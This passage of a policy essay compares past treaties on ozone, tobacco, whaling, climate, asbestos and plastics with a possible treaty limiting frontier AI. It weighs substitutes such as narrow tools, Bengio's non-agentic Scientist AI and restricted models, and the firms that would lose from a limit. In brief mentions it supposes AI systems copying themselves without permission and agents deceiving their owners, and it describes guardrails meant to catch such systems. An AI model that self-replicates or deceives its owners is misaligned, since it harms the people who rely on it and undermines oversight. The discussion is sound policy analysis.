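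Kyoto is a poor test of that idea because so few companies broke with their industry. BP left the main American business lobby against climate rules before the Kyoto meeting, but leaving a lobby is not the same as supporting a binding limit. In 1997, oil companies had no substitute for oil that they could sell at a similar price.

### Asbestos: a substitute and a veto

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the form of asbestos that companies still mine and sell, mostly for cement roofing and pipes. Its fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. More than 60 countries have banned asbestos, and builders there use cement sheets reinforced with cellulose or synthetic fibres instead. These substitutes are therefore much more developed than CFC substitutes were in 1987.

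Governments have nevertheless failed for about 20 years to agree on a mild restriction on trade in chrysotile asbestos. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 covers trade in hazardous chemicals and pesticides but does not ban any of them. Once the Parties list a chemical, each importing government decides whether to accept shipments, and exporting countries must respect the decision. The convention's expert committee recommended listing chrysotile in time for the 2006 meeting, but a listing needs the consent of every Party, and a few have repeatedly refused, most recently in 2025.

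Canada was the best-known opponent at first. Its last mines stopped production in 2011, and in 2012 its government said it would no longer object. At the next meeting, in 2013, Russia (the world's largest producer), Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe and others refused. Winning over Canada changed nothing because the decision required consensus, whereas winning over Spain made a real difference in the whaling vote, which needed a three-quarters majority.

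The mining companies also lack DuPont's reason to change sides, because other firms make the replacement fibres. A listing would cost the mines little at first, and exporters presumably resist it because an official warning would encourage more importers to ban asbestos. They can't easily negotiate a weaker one, because the Parties either list a chemical or don't. In Montreal, by contrast, the European governments that wanted a freeze could settle for a 50% cut.

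### Plastics: talks without a deal

In March 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution and aimed to finish in two years. The mandate, given in EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*, covers the full life of plastic, including its production. Talks in Busan, South Korea, in 2024 were meant to be the last but ended without a deal, as did a further session in Geneva in August 2025.

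The main dispute is over whether to limit plastic production. A large group of states wants to curb it, while a smaller group of oil-producing states wants the treaty to concentrate on waste (Millard 2026, *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks*). Plastic is made mostly from oil and gas, so those states would lose from a production limit but not from better waste collection. Delegates also disagree about finance and about whether the rules should be binding worldwide or left to each country (The New Indian Express, *UN Plastics treaty talks regain momentum*).

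Substitutes for plastic are harder to assess than substitutes for CFCs, because plastic is many materials with thousands of uses. Refillable bottles can replace some of the single-use items that make up half of plastic production, but a hospital can't replace sterile tubing so easily. A group of consumer-goods companies, including Unilever and Nestlé, has called for binding global rules. These companies buy plastic rather than make it, so their support is more like that of refrigerator makers than that of DuPont.

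The committee has worked by consensus, which lets the oil producers block agreement. In February 2026 it made an exception and voted to replace a chairman who had resigned. Kuwait, Iran and Russia wanted more time to find a candidate everyone could accept, but after hours of talks the delegates elected Julio Cordano of Chile in two rounds. They voted only on a chairman, not on any part of the text, so one campaigner was premature in telling Millard that the treaty had "escaped the consensus trap". If a majority did adopt a treaty by vote, it would also have to decide what to do about oil producers that refused to join and kept selling plastic.

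Progress since then has been slow. Officials had expected negotiations to resume later in 2026, but the next round is now set for March 2027 and the production limit is still in dispute, according to Jendrischik's *Plastikabkommen* (2026). CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that Cordano thinks a deal is possible then. Campaigners are less hopeful and say that a new negotiating document weakens key measures, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026). If they are right, governments may succeed only in signing a treaty that the oil producers can accept.

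### Is an obeyed treaty an effective one?

Governments keep most of the treaties they make, and violations usually go unpunished. Some scholars concluded that governments need advice and technical help more than enforcement to comply. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which treaties to make, so high compliance may mean that a treaty required little. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still plays few wrong notes because it has switched to easier music.

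They measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties offer more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger punishments. In simplified form, a state will comply if

gain from cheating ≤ *L* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ),

where *L* is what it loses in each period of punishment, *n* is the number of periods, and *d* is the present value of a dollar one period from now. With *d* at 0.95, the bracket comes to 1.85 for a two-period punishment and to 19 for a permanent one. In their worked example of two countries cutting tariffs, a 5% cut needs a threat of two periods of punishment. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

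Downs and his co-authors count the Montreal Protocol among the shallow treaties. They cite economists who found that it required cuts that polluters were already willing to make, and they note that most of the cuts came before ratification. This is partly right for the 50% target, which Europe's spray-can makers could help to meet cheaply. But before 1987 DuPont had expected production to keep rising, and companies that cut early may have done so because they saw the treaty coming. The "shallow" label also fits the later phase-out poorly. The Protocol included trade measures against countries outside it, which is the kind of enforcement that Downs and his co-authors argue a deep treaty needs.

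*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) gives enforcement some further support. It reviewed 224 studies that tried to measure what treaties achieved, but only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. Those studies covered 53 treaties, one of the researchers told Nautilus. Steven Hoffman also led the study that found no overall effect of the tobacco treaty on smoking.

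Trade and finance treaties had measurable effects of the kind governments intended, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security did not. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design choice that showed promise in those fields. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

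These averages are weak evidence about any one treaty. Many of the treaties are about human rights or war and threaten no industry, and an average near zero can hide a few large successes. Governments may also accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. Trade treaties also benefit from lobbying by exporters in every member country, who profit from them.

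### The six cases compared

In the table, "losers" means the governments that acted for the threatened industry, and "outside pressure" means a penalty for states that refused to join or comply.

| Case | Substitute | Losers | Industry defection | Decision rule | Outside pressure | Strength of obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1987 | Partly ready | European governments; won a weaker text | Yes, DuPont, for a cap | Ratification by states with two-thirds of consumption | Trade measures | 50% cut, later a phase-out |
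| Tobacco, 2003 | No | A few governments; won a weaker text | No | Two-thirds vote, though negotiators sought consensus | None | Firm on marketing, weak on tax; sales stay legal |
| Whaling, 1982 | Yes for oil, partly for meat | Seven votes, two short of blocking | No | Three-quarters vote | American threats against fishing | Zero catch, but members could opt out |
| Climate, 1997 | Not at a similar price | United States stayed out | Very little | 55 ratifications, with 55% of industrial countries' emissions | None | About a 5% cut for industrial countries only |
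| Chrysotile asbestos, since 2006 | Yes | A few exporting states | None among the mines | Consensus | None | Would require only importers' consent |
| Plastics, since 2022 | Depends on the use | Oil-producing states | Buyers of plastic, not its makers | Consensus so far | None | None agreed |

A substitute was neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. Governments adopted the tobacco treaty without one, and they can't agree to list asbestos even though it has several. Substitutes seem to matter more for how strict a treaty can be. CFCs and whale products had substitutes, and governments eventually set the limit on each at zero, while cigarettes had none and remained legal. This pattern rests on only three successful cases, and whalers had lost most of their market before the vote.

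The decision rule separates the cases better. In both of the stalled negotiations, a handful of states can block a decision. But seeking consensus doesn't always prevent agreement. The tobacco negotiators also sought consensus, with a vote to fall back on, and reluctant governments could bargain for weaker language or stay out. A consensus rule probably does the most harm when, as with asbestos, the opponents have nothing to gain from a compromise and the majority has no other way to proceed.

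None of the three successes began with governments imposing a strict and complete ban on states that opposed it. But asbestos shows that modest demands aren't enough by themselves.

Outside pressure helps explain what happened after countries adopted the ozone and whaling agreements. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable penalty, and the United States stayed out. The evidence on enforcement also suggests that such pressure matters, although nearly every country joined the tobacco treaty without it.

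The evidence that industry defection helps secure a treaty comes only from ozone. The tobacco and whaling agreements passed even though no major producer broke with its industry to support them. No major producer has broken with its industry over asbestos or plastics either, so none of the failures here shows what happens when a leading producer supports a treaty that other governments can veto.

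## Is there a substitute for the AI that a treaty would forbid?

Whether AI has a substitute depends on what a treaty forbids. Governments could ban a use, such as making sexual images of real people, or a behaviour, such as a system copying itself onto other computers without permission. They could also forbid companies to develop any system above some level of capability, whatever its purpose. Most developers could obey a ban on a harmful use and keep nearly all their customers. A limit on capability would be harder for them to accept, because capability is a large part of what those customers pay for.

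### Banning a use or a behaviour

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), nobody may sell a system built for this purpose, or any system that lacks reasonable measures to prevent it. Deliberately using AI to make such material is also illegal. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

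For the maker of a general image generator, the substitute is the same generator with safeguards. These can include training the model to refuse certain requests and adding classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's output. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) notes that many providers already had internal rules against the banned content. The ban does not affect legal nudity. A large developer therefore loses few sales, while the sellers of "nudify" apps lose their whole business and have hardly any politicians to defend them. The European Commission had not proposed the ban, but the Council and the Parliament each added it during negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

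The EU ban on sexualized deepfakes was easy to agree because it cost little, but that does not make it easy to enforce. Nine of the ten most popular "nudify" websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators. One day is too soon to judge a law, but regulators will still find it hard to reach sites hosted outside the EU.

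Few customers want an AI system that copies itself without permission, since an operator who needs more copies can simply start them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that some operators might still release self-replicating systems for profit. The cost of a ban on self-replication depends mostly on whether developers can reliably stop their systems from copying themselves. If they can't, the only sure way to comply is to avoid building systems capable of it, and the ban becomes a limit on capability.

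### Narrow tools

One proposed substitute for the most capable systems is a collection of narrower ones. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, makes this proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). He argues that governments should close the "gates" to AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people, but let developers go on building "tool AI", which lacks at least one of those properties. A driverless car acts by itself but can only drive. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is better than people at one task and takes no actions. A chatbot that only answers questions is general, but its user decides what to do with the answers.

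Specialised AI tools are the most mature of the proposed substitutes because people already use them. Some companies claim that theirs outperform general models at particular jobs. LawSites' *AI Legal Research Startup Descrybe Launches Legal Reasoning Tool* (2026) describes a legal tool that its maker says beat ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on bar exam questions. The company ran the test itself, asked each question once, and used a general model to mark the answers. The questions were also multiple choice, so the results are weak evidence of whether the tool can draft a contract.

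Narrow products may also depend on general ones. The legal AI company Harvey built its Tenet model by further training Kimi K3, a general model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. If a treaty stopped general models from improving, Harvey could keep using Kimi K3 but would have no better model on which to build future versions. AlphaFold is less dependent on general models because its developers trained it mainly on biological data.

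Tools suit buyers who can describe the job in advance, but not those who want to hand over a whole job and let the system work out the steps. Leading developers are competing to build agents for this purpose, meaning systems that pursue goals with little supervision. HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume* lists booking flights, writing code, negotiating with other programs and replacing workers among their intended uses.

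Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest intermediate designs, in which an agent is made safer by narrowing what it knows, restricting the actions it can take, or limiting how far ahead it can plan. Each restriction also reduces what a customer can delegate to the agent.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to found modern machine learning, proposes a "Scientist AI" that could be as knowledgeable as the best agents but would take no actions. It would instead estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Today's leading models first learn to imitate human writing, then receive rewards for answers that people like. Bengio thinks both steps can teach a system to pursue goals that nobody chose.

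*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the design into three stages. First, software relabels the training data. If a web page claims that a drug cures a disease, the software records only that somebody made the claim and leaves open whether the drug works. Next, a model called the Predictor learns to estimate probabilities from this fixed dataset. Training rewards it for explaining the data and never for what happens after people read its answers, so training should not teach it to influence them. Finally, separate guardrail code checks each answer before anyone sees it.

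The guardrail compares the chance of some specified harm if the system gives an answer with the chance if it stays silent. In simplified form, it withholds the answer when

logit(*p* if released) − logit(*p* if withheld) ≥ *α*,

where *p* is the Predictor's estimate of the chance of harm, logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *α* is a limit that people choose. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the left-hand side is about 0.70. A limit of 0.5 would block the answer, and a limit of 1 would let it through.

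This check fails if the Predictor understates the harm. Bengio and his co-authors therefore set an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of untrained Predictors with similar scores on the training objective. *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

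Those two values are invented, because nobody has measured *C* or *R* for a real system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both should be small, because a dangerous Predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way over many answers, and nothing in its training would push it towards doing so. Their argument is plausible, but the conclusion depends mostly on it. They acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once one accepts the assumption about *C*.

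Scientist AI was still under development in late 2026. The July paper lists requirements for the relabelling step but gives no finished algorithm. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system, according to LawZero (2026). The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. A LawZero staff member said an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude might come "maybe at the end".

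A guardrail of this kind would make existing agents safer to sell, so it would complement them and could increase demand for them. Only the full system could replace an agent, and only for some buyers. It might forecast events, propose hypotheses or assess medical evidence, but it wouldn't run a company's accounts.

Even in research, some users want more than this. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) argues that biomedical research needs systems that reason over days to months and keep learning from slow, noisy experiments. A Scientist AI could suggest experiments, and its developers could use the results in a later round of training. A laboratory could learn faster by including each result and the system's earlier answers in the next question, but Bengio's 2025 proposal identifies this loop as the way to turn a Scientist AI into an agent. The slower process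 of retraining might still satisfy many laboratories, since in Zitnik's account scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

A treaty could also ban this substitute by accident. Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that LawZero will need resources on the scale of today's frontier models to train it (reported in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). A treaty that capped capability or computing power for every system would stop LawZero as well as its rivals. To allow a Scientist AI, governments would need to exempt systems that don't act and check that nobody had turned one into an agent.

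### Cheaper and restricted models

The simplest replacement for a forbidden model is one already on sale. If governments froze capability at today's level, users would keep everything they have now and lose only the improvements they expect. The CFC phase-out was harsher in this respect because it affected equipment that people already owned.

Some businesses already look for cheaper ways to get most of what the best models offer. Harvey reports promising early results for Tenet on legal performance and cost-efficiency. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson Technical Report* describes a general model aimed at professional work, which the company says it built with far less computing power and fewer staff than people usually think necessary. Both companies are describing their own products, so their claims need independent testing. If the claims hold up, many professional buyers could do without the most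 expensive models. But a treaty that limited spending or computing power would also miss some very capable systems.

Developers can also build a powerful model and restrict who uses it. In spring 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which it had warned could help hackers, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Or they can sell a version that refuses dangerous requests. Most customers never ask a model to break into a computer, so they would hardly notice the refusals. Security companies would lose more, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. An intelligence agency might want the very function the developer had withheld.

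However, a developer that restricts access to a model still has to build it. Anthropic had already built Mythos when it limited the release. A restricted version is a good substitute for an open release if the main danger is that customers will misuse the model. But if the danger is that the developer will lose control of the model or that somebody will steal it, the developer has already taken that risk by building the full version.

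| Proposed substitute | State in late 2026 | Needs it could meet | Needs it would leave unmet | Would a capability limit allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | On sale | Defined tasks, such as predicting protein shapes | Handing over a varied job | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Research, with a guardrail planned first | Forecasts, hypotheses, safety checks | Work that requires action | Only with an exemption |
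| Existing or cheaper general models | On sale | Much routine professional work | Problems that today's models can't solve | Yes, if below the limit |
| Restricted frontier models | In limited use | Ordinary work without the dangerous functions | Advanced security work, military uses | No, if the full model is above the limit |

### What if capability is the product?

The main objection to all four substitutes is that they leave some needs unmet, as the table shows. HFC-134a cools a car much as CFC-12 did, but a buyer who wants a more capable AI system gets less of what they are paying for from a weaker one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth on the order of $10 quadrillion in today's money. No such estimate can be precise, but it helps explain why investors will spend so much. Governments also want AI for military advantage, and a good system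 is a poor substitute for one that is better than a rival's.

The objection applies to some buyers much more than others. Suppose an advanced agent costs $40 a month and an older model costs $5. A small firm that wants its letters translated gets $100 worth of work a month from the agent and $85 from the older model. After fees, it gains $60 from the agent and $80 from the older model, so it would choose the older model even without a treaty. A second firm could hand over a whole job to the agent and get $1,000 worth of work a month, compared with $85 from the older model. A ban on the agent would reduce this firm's monthly gain from $960 to $80, a loss of $880. A survey that counted customers might find that half of them had a good substitute, even though the treaty would destroy most of the value to customers.

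Aguirre replies that people can get AI's benefits from powerful tools under human control. This is convincing for needs such as protein prediction, which a specialised system already meets, but less convincing for the second firm, which wants the agent because nobody has to supervise it.

A better reply is that companies and states often want capability because their rivals may get it first, so each loses less under a limit that binds everyone than under one that binds only some. Refrigerator makers were in a similar position with CFC substitutes. The argument works only if each side can verify that the others are complying. It also doesn't apply to benefits unrelated to rivalry, such as finding a cure several years sooner.

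Buyers also care whether they can trust a system, so an agent that deceives its owner is worth less to them than its test scores suggest. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues hope that a safer route to AI's benefits would make it easier for countries to agree on limits. The money from Canada and Germany shows that some governments will pay for such a route. But ministers from both countries also presented the project as a way to strengthen their technological sovereignty, so they evidently want their own AI capability as well as safety. Neither country is home to the leading frontier developers, so both have less to lose by supporting an alternative than the United States or China would.

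Substitutes for frontier AI in defined tasks are at least as ready as substitutes for CFCs were in 1987. But frontier AI has no close substitute for doing autonomous work or gaining military advantage, and the buyers who want these have the strongest reasons to pay for the most capable systems.

### Could a limit produce the missing substitutes?

Dugoua found that the Montreal Protocol prompted much of the research on CFC substitutes, so the lack of a finished substitute needn't rule out a limit on AI. A developer that spent frontier-scale sums on a safer system that can't act for its customers would lose sales to rivals whose systems can, a problem chemical companies would have recognised. This may be one reason LawZero has relied on donors and governments. If a treaty restricted agents, commercial developers would have more reason to fund the alternatives.

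The form of the limit would affect whether a treaty prompted research into substitutes. The American aerosol ban prompted little research because spray-can makers could fit pumps. The EU's ban on intimate images will probably lead developers to improve their filters. Filters are enough to comply, so the ban gives developers no reason to design a different kind of AI.

Governments might begin with a rule short of a ban, for example by requiring an independent guardrail on each advanced agent. LawZero hopes to deliver a guardrail first, and such a rule would create a market for it. Governments could then see how well a non-agentic system worked before deciding whether to demand more. But a working guardrail could make agents seem safe enough to keep, and interest in replacing them could fade.

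Research on AI substitutes would also start from a weaker position than research on CFC substitutes did. In 1987, chemists already knew roughly which molecules to work on. AI researchers don't yet know whether a Scientist AI can match the accuracy of today's models, and its safety theorem depends on quantities that nobody has measured. A limit could lead to a lot of spending on research without producing a design that works.

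Compliance would also be harder to measure. Governments could set CFC limits by weight, and scientists could detect illegal production by measuring the air. AI capability has no agreed unit. Agency is also a matter of degree. In the 2025 proposal, it depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals and the range of actions open to it. Computing power is easier to measure, but limiting it would encourage companies to get more capability from less computing. The first CFC limits had a similar gap, since they didn't cover carbon tetrachloride.

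A safer AI system can also become dangerous after its developer has delivered it, unlike HFC-134a, which doesn't turn into a CFC in a customer's refrigerator. A user can make a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting the results. A Scientist AI might also carry a risk of its own, as HFCs did for the climate. Its honest answers could show a malicious user how to build a weapon unless a guardrail blocked them, and the safety argument of Bengio, Richardson and colleagues doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

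## Who would lose from an AI prohibition, and could they be outvoted or paid?

CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's sales and 0.5% of Hoechst's, so either company could have survived losing the whole business. Several of the companies that train the most capable AI models, or supply the chips for them, sell little else. A limit on frontier development would cost them a great deal, even if existing models stayed on sale.

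### Companies with little else to sell

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives its revenue as $16.96 billion for July to September and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

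Its rival OpenAI is still private, and most figures for it come from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) takes its third-quarter figure from one such source and notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue, a projection from recent sales, conflict. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) attributed that figure in late September to people familiar with the company's finances. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report that also relies on unnamed people, gives $50 billion for the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Reuters could not verify that report, but its own source had given the same figure for September (The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter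 revenue targets, WSJ reports*). The lower figure is more consistent with a $10 billion quarter, which works out at $40 billion a year.

Nvidia, which designs the chips that most developers use, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it.

| Company and period | Product at risk | Sales | Share of the company's sales |
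|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, late 1980s | CFCs | About $600 million a year | 2% |
| Nvidia, quarter to October 2026 | Data-centre equipment | $107.6 billion in three months | 93% |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | AI models and services | $16.96 billion in three months | Nearly all |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | AI models and services | About $10 billion in three months (unnamed source) | Nearly all |

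The last column overstates the initial cost of a limit, because developers could keep selling today's models and would still need chips to run them. They would mainly lose growth, but they have already promised to pay for the computing power that growth would require. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, or 15 years of revenue at $50 billion a year. Nvidia's own commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

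Sales could still grow under a limit as more businesses adopted existing models, but probably not by enough to cover these sums. ICI had a similar reason to resist CFC limits in 1987, since it had just expanded its plant, but it could fall back on its other chemicals.

### Investors, cloud companies and users

The same few companies supply, finance and partly own the AI developers. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic, and each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the price set in Anthropic's share sale. AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC together bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). OpenAI is also a major customer of Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle.

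The largest cloud companies spent $60.1 billion on Nvidia's data-centre products in one quarter, and that was only part of their capital spending. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other large businesses, so they could survive a limit as DuPont survived the loss of CFCs. They would still lose a great deal on their shares in AI developers and on data centres built for customers who could no longer expand.

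Anthropic's share sale spread ownership more widely, but the company offered only about 5 to 7% of itself. It set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for individual investors (Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Index funds may buy up to 30% of them by the end of the year, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Those funds would then own around 2% of the company. As more developers list their shares, more people's savings will depend on them. Savers seldom organise, but a finance minister would worry about a fall in the market.

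Users are the most scattered group. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing. Few of them would campaign for improvements they haven't seen.

Businesses are buying more AI. Mills's sources said OpenAI's sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Nvidia's sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other enterprises almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion a quarter. The businesses with the most to lose are those that hope to hand whole jobs to AI agents. They could publicly support a campaign funded by AI developers, much as CFC users did through the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy.

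### Does it help that there are so few developers?

In a discussion that Dlal started on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, one participant called ozone an exceptionally easy problem, partly because so few plants made CFCs. Another replied that AI was also concentrated in a few laboratories in one country, so governments could pause it for a while without much difficulty.

A limit is easier to negotiate and enforce when there are few producers, because officials have fewer companies to persuade, inspect and, if necessary, compensate. Within a company, control can rest with even fewer people. Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, hold 50.1% of its votes, so its other shareholders can't outvote them.

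Olson's theory, however, predicts that a company with a great deal at stake will pay for a lobbying campaign by itself. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. If a limit would halve that value, a $100 million campaign that made the limit one percentage point less likely would be worth $5.5 billion to shareholders, 55 times its cost. DuPont made about $18 million a year from CFCs at the 3% margin it earned in the early 1980s, so a $100 million campaign would have used up more than five years of that profit.

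The two arguments apply at different stages. Having few producers helps a government that has already decided to act, but if those producers stand to lose most of their value, they will make it harder for any government to reach that decision. The ozone negotiators had few producers to deal with and avoided most of this resistance, because those producers had little to lose. The participant who replied to Dlal was thinking of a short pause, which would also cost developers much less than a permanent limit.

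But rich companies don't always get their way. The Korea Times reports that AI arguably helped the Democrats, many of whom are sceptical of data centres, make large gains in the American midterm elections of November 2026. People who each lose a little from AI in general may not organise, but those who live near a proposed data centre have a lot at stake and already know their neighbours.

### Two countries that a majority can't bind

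Most governments have no frontier AI developer to protect, just as most members of the International Whaling Commission had no whaling fleet in 1982, so a campaign to recruit their votes might work. But those members gave up almost nothing by voting against whaling, whereas many governments expect AI to make their countries richer. Xi Jinping, China's president, warned in July 2026 that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A poor country might see a cap on capability as such an injustice, much as India saw the CFC limits as unfair until rich countries offered to pay.

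A treaty backed by a large majority would still bind only the states that joined it. The United States and China could decline to sign an AI treaty, and most of the development it was meant to limit would then remain lawful. The tobacco treaty could work without the United States, but a country that bans frontier AI development at home gets little protection from a dangerous system trained abroad.

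The American government opposes a limit. At an Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, President Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", though he called for care in managing the technology's "bad elements". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argues that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

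Xi is friendlier to international rules. He calls for global cooperation on AI. In Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This falls short of accepting a cap on what Chinese companies may build. China is also behind the United States, so a freeze at today's level would preserve the American lead unless it gave China time to catch up.

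### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue. In announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

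In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, the incident channel was still only an agreement in principle, and its scope was unclear (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

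To run such a channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, says Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to pass on. He suggests that an agent breaking into computers in the other country would probably qualify. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, says that September's limited results may already be close to the most that relations between the US and China allow.

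The Shenzhen meeting produced one more substantial result. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without one. Xinhua's account is more general. If Bessent's version is right, the two countries have accepted a restriction on a use of AI. They give up little by doing so, because few commanders want a machine to start a war by itself. Both remain free to build the most capable systems they can, and neither has said how it would check the other's compliance.

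Three days before the meeting, the American government tightened its controls on advanced chips, and the Chinese government threatened countermeasures. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and still had to settle tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce.

### Closing markets to outsiders

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol made outsiders lose export markets. An AI treaty could similarly bar its members from buying services that depend on a model built in breach of the limit. Let *R* be what a developer would earn each year if it ignored the limit and could sell everywhere, *C* what it would earn if it complied, and *s* the share of its sales that come from member states. If members close their markets to it, the developer does better by complying when

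*C* > (1 − *s*) × *R*, or *s* > 1 − *C*/*R*.

Suppose a developer would earn $100 billion by ignoring a strict limit and $60 billion by obeying it. Treaty members could make obeying more profitable by closing their markets to violators, but only if they accounted for more than 40% of the developer's sales. If a milder rule reduced its earnings only to $90 billion, the threshold would fall to 10%. A fairly small coalition can therefore enforce a modest rule this way, but enforcing a strict one takes most of the world's big buyers, probably including the developer's home country.

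The European Union is the most obvious candidate to lead such a coalition, since it already fines foreign companies that break its AI rules. Its members would have reason to act if they feared frontier systems they could neither build nor control. But acting would deprive their businesses of the best tools, and an American government that opposes foreign regulation of AI might well retaliate.

Inspectors would also have trouble telling which model produced a finished report or a piece of software. The ozone negotiators had the same problem with circuit boards, which didn't readily show whether they had been washed in CFC-113. Members would have to inspect how developers train their models, and a state outside the treaty would have no duty to admit their inspectors.

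A treaty could penalize states that leave as well as those that never join. A state that withdrew might lose access to members' markets, and its developers might lose legal protection there against claims for damage. These penalties would help keep members in the treaty, but they would also give a government that expects to want more capable AI later less reason to join.

### Withholding chips

The United States already uses its control of advanced chips to influence other countries. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. The rule of 16 November is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips in data centres abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the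 United States.

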